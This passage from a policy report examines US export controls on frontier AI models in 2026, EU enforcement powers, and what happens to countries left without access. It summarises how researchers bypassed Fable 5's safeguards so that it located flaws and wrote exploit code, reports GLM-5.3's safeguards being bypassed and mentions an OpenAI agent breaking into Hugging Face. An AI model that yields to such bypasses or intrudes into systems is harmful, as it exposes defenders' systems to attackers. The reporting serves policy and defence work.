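A partner that kept Mythos Preview could keep scanning its code, so it lost an improvement rather than the whole capability. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than the listed American ones did. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to domestic and international partners. A one-line update on 1 July announced that access to both models was back, but did not mention foreign partners. Ending the licence requirement removed the legal obstacle, but foreign partners' access then depended on talks between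 Anthropic and the US government.

### The disputed bypass of Fable's safeguards

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI czar David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic replied on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

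Anthropic reported on 30 June that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit. If this is right, the order did little to keep that particular help from a foreign attacker, who could have got it from Kimi.

But the comparison covers only the results the Amazon researchers obtained. The same technique, used on harder targets, might have produced more dangerous results that weaker models could not match. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skill specific to Mythos, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and saw only questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Still, Anthropic's first statement described minor, already known flaws and did not mention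 the exploit code, which made the finding sound less serious than it did in the later account.

The government has published less. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Publishing CAISI's assessment, with the dangerous details removed, would do more to settle the dispute than further statements from either side.

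Even if the bypass was serious, the order was a poor remedy for it. The order applied to foreign persons, so it did not bind an American criminal who could use the same technique. A weakness in Fable's safeguards also does not explain why Mythos 5 was blocked, since that model had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. Semafor reports a separate American worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would explain why the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American.

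The practical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding work more often. The company is drafting a common scale for rating such bypasses, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would cover how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

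Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The two accounts differ most on the second, since a technique that worked on many kinds of target would be much closer to what Sacks described. A government could use such a scale to set a threshold for intervention, but its own testers would need to do the scoring because the developer has an interest in a low score.

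### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to; the government did not issue an export order. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do before the limited release began on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It also told the government who the first partners were.

The company called this a "short-term step" and the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

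A request is quicker to make than a licence rule and easier to drop, but it leaves excluded users fewer ways to seek access. When a model is under export control, a foreign company that needs it can have the developer apply for a licence, and a customer can challenge the order in court. With GPT-5.6, there was no published order to challenge and no procedure for a hospital in Canada to ask to join the first group.

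Kessler's testimony makes it harder to treat the two cases as separate, though the episode does not prove that OpenAI acted under threat. A congressman asked him whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. Because Kessler heads the licensing agency, a developer that hears this has good reason to accept the next request.

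### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions for the June order. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the regulations that implement the act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

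The second provision is much narrower than the order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement that also covers ordinary users, such as a dentist in Norway.

Before the government identifies an emerging technology under the first provision, the Act requires an interagency and public-notice process. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His answer leaves open whether such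 a letter can replace the process the Act requires.

The hardest legal problem with using export controls is establishing that access to a model is an export. Showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release" of that technology. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule under which theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that industry has relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. All three were still on the agency's website in June.

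Commerce's best response is probably that distillation can give a rival some of the technology through the model's answers alone. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations expressly exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The distillation argument also seems to support only limits on accounts that send millions of suspicious requests, not a ban on somebody who asks the model to correct a letter.

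Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was already public, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated. This would be difficult to argue alongside the previous defence, because Anthropic would be claiming both that users never received the technology and that it had already disseminated the technology to them.

Other statutes would not have given the government a clearly better case. The Treasury uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for sanctions, and its Russian sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred using the act against "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

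The June case ended without a court ruling on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). A government that withdraws such an order within weeks can avoid a ruling and then rely on the same legal theory again.

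Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. BIS had lobbied for it, which suggests that the agency doubted its existing powers.

### The November rule on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access again in a rule dated 15 November, this time to hardware. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its subject as advanced chips and servers. The rule does not require a licence to use an American AI model, so it does not change the position of a bank in Frankfurt that sends prompts to a model in Virginia.

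The rule concerns companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country on an American list of restricted destinations. These companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in a third country. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will give such companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them.

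The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre in Dubai first serves local firms and later rents the same chips to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. The agency has a firmer legal basis for this than it had in June, because the chips are physical goods that left the United States, while Mythos 5's weights had not left.

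The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is still open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The firm doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule while the Remote Access Security Act remains a bill. If courts accept that BIS can regulate rented computing power, the Commerce Department could cite the decision to defend a future order on models, but it would still have to address the fact that the model itself had not left the United States.

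The rule also affects models indirectly. As WilmerHale interprets it, a data centre's supplier may have to consider whether a permitted customer is using the chips to train or provide AI models for a restricted company. A cloud firm in Singapore could therefore come under the rule by running a model for Chinese clients, but only because of the hardware it uses.

The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The repeal removes the entry that had put model weights on the control list (National Law Review, 2026). So in November the government extended its control over rented chips but deleted its only listed control on weights, the part of a model that fits export law best. It can still send another letter to a particular developer.

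A published rule could also open access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models with defined technical characteristics in a temporary category on the control list, so that developers would know what concerns the government. BIS could exempt named allied countries, as it does for many other sensitive goods. A hospital in Munich would then know in advance whether a new control applied to it, whereas under the June arrangement it could learn this only from a list that Lutnick was free to change.

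### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Unlike export controls, the EU's AI Act applies when a provider places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties.

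The European Commission can first demand documents and other information, and must state the legal basis and purpose of its demand. If the information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can then require the provider to fix a problem, and under Article 93 it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw it.

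A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May. On a turnover of that size, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

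These powers take longer to use than an American "is informed" letter, but a company can see what the Commission wants and why, and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. They also give the EU a right, which AISI lacks, to test a model whether or not the developer is willing.

### When a developer does not offer the model in Europe

The Act does not oblige anyone to sell a model in the EU. If a developer offers a restricted model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September, it has not placed that model on the European market. The Commission's power to restrict sales does not help here, because the EU wants more access. The Commission also cannot block a company's other products to force it to offer the restricted model, since its measures have to address a breach of the Act or a serious risk from the model concerned.

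The Commission has a stronger case when the developer sells a public version of the same model in Europe, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. The Commission could argue that its power to evaluate Fable covers what the model can do with the safeguards off. Its July 2025 guidelines support this argument because they treat a provider's later work on a trained model as part of that model's lifecycle, not as a new model. Anthropic could answer that Mythos 5 is a separate product with separate customers. The Act does not directly settle the point.

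A developer that gives a restricted model to a few European partners may bring it under the EU AI Act, which covers models supplied for commercial use in the EU even if they are free. That would let the Commission request information about the model and test it. But if a single partner were enough to trigger all of the Act's duties, a developer might hesitate to admit its first one, such as a German power company. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating in advance how it will treat small defensive programmes.

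American export law could block even a valid European demand. If the Commission asked to evaluate a model and Washington then sent the developer a letter like the one of 12 June, the developer would need an American licence to give the Commission's experts access, because they are foreign persons. Without a licence, it could break American law, refuse the Commission and risk a fine, or withdraw the model from Europe, which would probably be the cheapest option.

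The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance and assess risk, but it must keep what it learns about the provider's technology confidential. It cannot pass the model on to hospitals and banks so that they can search their own code for vulnerabilities. To get them that access, a European government still needs an offer from the developer and, under an order like June's, permission from the US government.

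## The effects of leaving countries out

A hospital in an excluded country has to secure its systems without the restricted model. At first, most attackers lack such a model too. The danger grows when an open-weight model with similar capabilities appears, because anyone can download it and the hospital may not have found its own flaws by then. How much exclusion harms the hospital depends largely on how soon the open-weight model appears.

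Exclusion also affects regulators, trust in American companies, and other countries' willingness to hold back models of their own. There is less evidence for these effects, and several of the most common claims about them are still predictions.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the gap in general capability has not been closing.

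The gap in cyber skills between leading open-weight models and closed models seems to have narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

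Both models did worse on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as a model seven months older that was not among the best at cyber tasks even at release. Its lag on long attacks is therefore probably longer than the headline range. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which supports the lower figure of four months.

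AISI warns that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first evidence on that came in July, when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten runs. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

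Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In one of their tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous.

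Epoch's researchers are more cautious. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Since GLM-5.3 launched in August, that makes it level with the frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An "equivalent" open model can therefore arrive months earlier for one task than for another.

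### Undefended systems and the head start in days

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what a late start costs. Let *A* be the day an equivalent open-weight model arrives, *S* the day a country's defenders get access to the restricted model, and *R* the number of days they need to find and repair their flaws. The margin is

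*M* = *A* − *S* − *R*.

A positive margin is time to spare, and a negative one is how long attackers have the capability before repairs are finished. The table assumes that repairs take 60 days and that the open model arrives on either day 120 (a lag of about four months) or day 210 (about seven months).

| Illustrative country | Access starts | Margin if the open model arrives on day 120 | Margin if it arrives on day 210 |
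|---|---|---|---|
| Early partner | Day 0 | 60 days to spare | 150 days to spare |
| Later partner | Day 48 | 12 days to spare | 102 days to spare |
| Excluded country | When the open model arrives | Exposed for 60 days | Exposed for 60 days |

A longer lag before a rival catches up gives the partners more time. It delays the excluded country's exposure but does not shorten it, because that country cannot start its repairs until attackers get the model and stays exposed until the repairs are finished.

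The result also depends heavily on repair time. If repairs take 150 days, even the early partner is exposed for 30 days, from the open model's arrival on day 120 until the repairs are finished. Repairs could realistically take that long, since maintainers were slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic's open-source scans found.

The actual dates in 2026 fall between the two cases. Anthropic admitted most of its foreign partners on 2 June, 56 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks, until about day 143 after the Mythos Preview announcement. If GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent to Mythos Preview and repairs take 60 days, the first American partners had 83 days to spare before the planned release of the weights, and the June partners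 had 27.

The calculation omits repairs that other people make. Suppose a country's systems contain 1,000 serious flaws, 700 in shared software and 300 in programs written locally, such as its tax system. If partners elsewhere fix all 700 and the country installs 80% of those patches in time, it still has 140 shared flaws and all 300 local ones, so most of the harm from exclusion occurs in the local systems.

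An excluded country can also start repairing its code before the open model arrives by using ordinary public models, as companies did in May. But attackers may get the capability early through theft or a leak.

Exposure does not always lead to an attack. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. No figures yet compare break-ins in countries with and without access, so the claim that exclusion has led to more successful attacks is unconfirmed.

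### Regulators who cannot test the model

A banking supervisor has to decide whether banks should install urgent patches within 30 days or within three days. The answer depends on how quickly an attacker with a new AI model could use a flaw to break in. A supervisor who cannot test the model, or ask a national institute to test it, has to rely on what the developer and a few foreign testers choose to publish.

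At their June summit, G7 leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. That same week, the American order barred nationals of the other six G7 countries from Anthropic's two newest models.

*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves the United States no better prepared for a shared crisis, such as a financial crash in which AI plays a part. It reasons that such a crisis would cross borders, and that officials would need common evidence and working relationships to handle it. AISI's tests give this some support, since they found unrequested behaviour in American models that American officials also need to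 know about.

Regulators without early access can partly make up for it by waiting for an open-weight model with similar capabilities. They can test that model in private with its safeguards removed, which is deeper access than developers normally give AISI. A supervisor in Brazil could use GLM-5.3 to learn roughly what Mythos Preview could do in April, but only months later. No public case shows a regulator making a bad decision because it lacked access, so the harm can be argued for but is hard to measure.

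### Trust in American suppliers

French President Emmanuel Macron said at the summit that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. He also expected progress on wider access within weeks. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi also worried about a sudden cut-off and said that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure, the French technology site Clubic reports.

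Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory, telling the leaders and AI executives that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models, since "our financial systems are interconnected". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

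Governments mostly bargained for access. At Evian they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, open to countries or companies, that would let members use the American models for defence. They reached no agreement, so Modi's request went unanswered there. Clubic reports that Washington had refused Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for a separate British exemption, though no other outlet is known to have confirmed this. Two weeks after the summit, the Commerce Department lifted its controls, and in October British lobbying reportedly helped AISI regain early access.

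Some governments also announced plans to depend less on American companies, though not simply in reaction to the order of 12 June. A few days after President Trump's executive order of 2 June, Canada presented a plan to help "middle powers" develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The European Commission announced a package that month to support European AI, cloud services and chips, and such a package takes far longer than a few days to prepare. The 12 June order gave supporters of these plans a strong example.

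Chatham House puts more weight on the unpredictability of American policy than on any single restriction. In June alone, Washington blocked access to Anthropic's two newest models, partly restored access to one, and then lifted the restrictions on both. The think tank says the EU was offered Mythos in early June and lost it days later. That may overstate the loss, because the offer was probably for the older Mythos Preview, which the US order does not seem to have covered.

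Unpredictable access causes a harm that steady exclusion does not. A country that knows it will get nothing can hire a security firm or build its own tools, but a partner that loses access halfway through its repairs may have no alternative ready. In the illustrative calculation, an 18-day interruption, the length of the June controls, would leave the later partner exposed for 6 days instead of finishing with 12 days to spare.

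Washington's reported reversal over AISI's access in the autumn fits the volatility that Chatham House describes. Chatham House also says this volatility is bad for investors but gives no figures, and Macron's remarks do not show that American companies lost customers. A drop in foreign sales or contract renewals after 12 June, compared with sales by non-American rivals, would be much better evidence.

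### A turn to open-weight and domestic models

An organisation that fears being cut off can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no American company holds the logs. It may also pay less. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A ministry may prefer a cheaper model that it can keep, even if it is several months behind, to the best model on terms that Washington can change overnight.

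Several forecasters expect exclusion to speed up this shift. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said that leaving open models out of the US review framework could give Chinese developers a "boost". South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that developers and businesses have new doubts about American reliability.

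All three are predictions or reports of how people felt. GLM-5.2 did attract many users in June, but the American order may not be the reason. Z.ai released the model four days after the order, and it was cheap and unusually capable. Separating these causes would require each country's download or purchase figures from before and after the order.

Many of the domestic projects that people cite are also older than the restrictions. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, two months before Mythos Preview. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These projects show that excluded countries have alternatives, but not that exclusion led countries to pursue them.

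Open models can also help with defence. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July. The Chinese security firm 360 claimed in June to have matched Mythos with a system that combines AI models, security data and automated tools, though nobody had independently verified this. An excluded country with skilled engineers may therefore be better able to defend itself than the calculation above suggests.

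### Asking outsiders to show restraint

Chinese developers partly determine how long the head start lasts, because they publish most of the strongest open-weight models. American officials have little to offer them. The US review framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that".

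Leaving a country out can give its government less reason to restrain local developers. Suppose a country's hospitals already use a restricted American model. If a local developer then publishes a similar one, the hospitals gain little and attackers gain a lot, so the government has a reason to ask the developer to wait. If the hospitals can't use the American model, the published one may be the first good tool they get, which gives the government a reason to welcome it.

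This argument is weaker for China than for most countries. Beijing could protect Chinese hospitals by having Z.ai supply them with its model privately, without publishing the weights. Countries without a developer like Z.ai depend more on published weights, and their support would matter if the allied group wanted wide diplomatic pressure on developers not to publish weights.

Z.ai did show some restraint with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done. But the delay was far shorter than the repair time in the example, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques. It is impossible to tell from one case whether Z.ai would have waited longer if Glasswing had included Chinese defenders,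 especially as the company also had commercial reasons to publish.

### RUSI's argument about fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel, traces these problems to "securitisation", the security studies term for treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics, with less debate and disclosure. Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves security attention, but objects that a few people now decide who may use it on terms that nobody outside can see.

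She expects fragmentation because each company and government sets its own rules. A researcher with access to one company's restricted model cannot tell how that access compares with another company's. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. She also reports that laboratories hesitate to open up to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The different tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence for this part of her argument.

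Hurel argues that countries without access will invest in their own models or rely on open ones, and that Chinese companies may gain influence as a result. She wrote while the June controls were in force and described every country except the United States as left out. That was true of the newest models at the time, but Glasswing's foreign partners had received Mythos Preview.

Her most original point is about capture, by which she means a government's ability to shape what a company sells and to whom. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone with the US government. A company that has just lost a government contract, or hopes to win one, will find it hard to refuse a request, and being a trusted partner can be worth money. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department at the end of June, which also cover future models, fit this description.

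Hurel thinks a shared, published standard would make such pressure easier to resist but would not remove it. She may be too hopeful, because a standard agreed by companies and testing institutes would not have stopped a legal order like the one Anthropic received. But it would have given Anthropic and its foreign partners public criteria for challenging the government's reasons.

Hurel also warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic security, such as proper logins and resistance to phishing. An excluded country can improve both without anyone's permission.

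### The case for exclusion

The strongest reason to exclude some states is that they would use the model to attack. Hurel cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model with custom tools to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. A restricted model with fewer safeguards would have been more useful to that group, and a state's promise to use such a model only for defence would be very hard to verify.

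Members of the allied group may use Mythos for attack as well as defence. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use it in cyber operations against adversaries. This explains why Beijing would doubt that the programme is purely defensive, though it does not weaken the American reason for excluding China.

The main risk of giving a friendly country access is a leak. The head-start calculation gives a rough estimate of how large that risk must be to justify excluding the country. Suppose 16 countries have access from day 0, an open model will arrive on day 120, and repairs take 60 days. Excluding a seventeenth country would leave it exposed for 60 days while it makes repairs.

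If the group admits that country and the model leaks to attackers on day 30, all 17 members are exposed for 30 days each, or 510 days in total. Let *p* be the extra chance of a leak that the new member brings. Admission reduces expected exposure if 510*p* is less than 60 days, so *p* must be below about 12%. Most close allies could probably meet that condition.

Careless admission would hurt the countries still outside most, and counting them lowers the acceptable risk. After a leak on day 30, attackers have the model for 90 days before those countries can get an open equivalent and begin their repairs. With 100 such countries, the leak adds 9,000 days of exposure, and the acceptable risk falls to 60 / 9,510, or about 0.6%.

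These numbers are based on the assumptions that all countries are equally large and that a leak would reach attackers who target everyone, so they exaggerate the danger. They still suggest that admission should depend on security and that a few well-protected recipients in a new country are safer than many. They give no reason to prefer an ally with weak security to a non-ally with strong security, unless the non-ally is likely to misuse the model deliberately.

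### Help that does not require access to the model

The allied group can reduce the harm to excluded countries by telling them what the model finds and what testers learn about it, without giving them the model itself.

| Help | What an excluded country can do with it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Repair shared software | Local programs, and machines that have not installed the update |
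| Private flaw reports | Fix a particular system before attackers learn of the flaw | Systems that nobody has searched |
| Warnings | Put money and staff into urgent defences | The location of the flaws |
| Test results | Judge how soon an attack could come and how capable it could be | Dangerous details that testers withhold |

Patches do the most good for the least risk, but only if they reach users quickly. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out which flaw the patch fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay by publishing the fix and sending out the update at nearly the same time. Countries can help by making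 sure hospitals and ministries install updates within days.

Flaw reports can also cover local software, if someone with access to the model searches the code at the owner's request. For example, a partner could scan the Kenyan tax authority's code and report the results only to the authority. Kenya would have to trust the partner with its code, and trust that no intelligence agency would hide a useful flaw for its own use. A rival such as China is unlikely to accept such an offer. Trust is a smaller obstacle for shared software, since the report goes to the maintainers.

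Warnings are easy to issue and can reach everyone. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A general warning can persuade a finance minister to pay for more security staff, but those staff cannot use it to decide which system to fix first.

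UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Security teams in any country could read that the model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Four days is too little time for most repairs, but teams could disconnect an old server or add staff to the night shift. Testers could give similar notice about restricted American models by publishing a model's capabilities, without the exploits, as soon as they confirm them.

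## Existing bodies and agreements that could coordinate access

AISI and CAISI chose to give the world four days' notice of Kimi K3, and no agreement obliges them to do it again. No international body decided who should get Mythos 5. Several existing groups could take on part of this work, although governments did not create any of them to decide who may use a restricted model.

### Six questions to ask of each body

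Membership matters most, because an agreement without the United States covers few restricted models and one without China covers few of the strongest open-weight models. A body that discusses unpatched flaws also needs vetted staff, secure networks and common rules for classified papers to keep its discussions secret. It must also act within weeks. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its June controls in 18 days, and Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, so a committee that meets once a year could easily have missed both.

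A government's promise of access is more credible if breaking it has legal or political consequences. Developers need a role in the coordinating body because they hold the models and can see who is using them. Countries outside the body need at least a way to receive its warnings and object to its decisions, since flaws in shared software threaten their hospitals too.

The table lists the answers to these questions for nine bodies, three of which may be unfamiliar. Pax Silica is a US-led group that protects AI supply chains. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, and the Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological materials.

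| Body | Who belongs | Can it keep secrets? | Can it act within weeks? | Can it bind members? | Do developers take part? | Can outsiders join or be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and Hiroshima AI Process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | No shared system for it | Yes, if members already agree | No | Yes, through voluntary reports | Yes, through a Friends Group |
| Five Eyes | US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Yes | Yes | No | No formal role | Only by co-signing some guidance |
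| NATO | 32 countries in Europe and North America | Yes | In a crisis | On defence, not on technology access | As suppliers | European countries, if every member agrees |
| International Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members, including Kenya and the EU | No shared system for it | Tests take months | No | They supply some models | By invitation |
| Pax Silica | US-led; ten countries signed its November declaration | The declaration sets no rules | Untested | No | In discussions | Yes, it grew quickly in 2026 |
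| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 countries, including Russia but not China | Confidential exchanges | No, its lists change about once a year | Only through national law | Through their own governments | If every member agrees; anyone can copy the lists |
| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China | Confidential exchanges | For refusals, not for lists | Only through national law | Through their own governments | If every member agrees; anyone can copy the lists |
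| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | No | No | No | In the dialogue | Every country already belongs |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | No public arrangement | Its incident channel was not working in mid-November | No | No known role | No |

### The G7 and the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 has agreed on what developers should do before they release an advanced model. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions. Under the code, developers should test for dangers such as offensive cyber skills and help with biological weapons, protect their models' weights, and share information about incidents with governments and each other.

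The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, built a reporting framework on the code and opened it in February 2025. Developers fill in a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as risk evaluation, information security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first companies to promise reports included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers.

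The OECD does not verify developers' answers to the Hiroshima process reporting framework, and none of the framework's seven parts covers which countries get a restricted model. If each developer also reported how many applications for access it had received, approved and refused from each country, outsiders could compare the companies' choices for the first time. Countries outside the G7 could push to add this question through the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, which more than 50 countries and regions have joined.

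The G7 is less suited to decisions about a particular model. It has no permanent staff, its presidency changes every January, and its leaders normally meet once a year. At Evian in June, they discussed a scheme for trusted partners but did not agree on one. The group can act quickly when its members want the same thing and have the national laws to do it. In February 2022, they coordinated sanctions on Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine. Access to American models is harder to coordinate because the other six members are asking the United States to grant it. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda for those talks.

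### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence. Its agencies exchange secret material every day under common rules, so they wouldn't need a new system to circulate a list of unpatched flaws.

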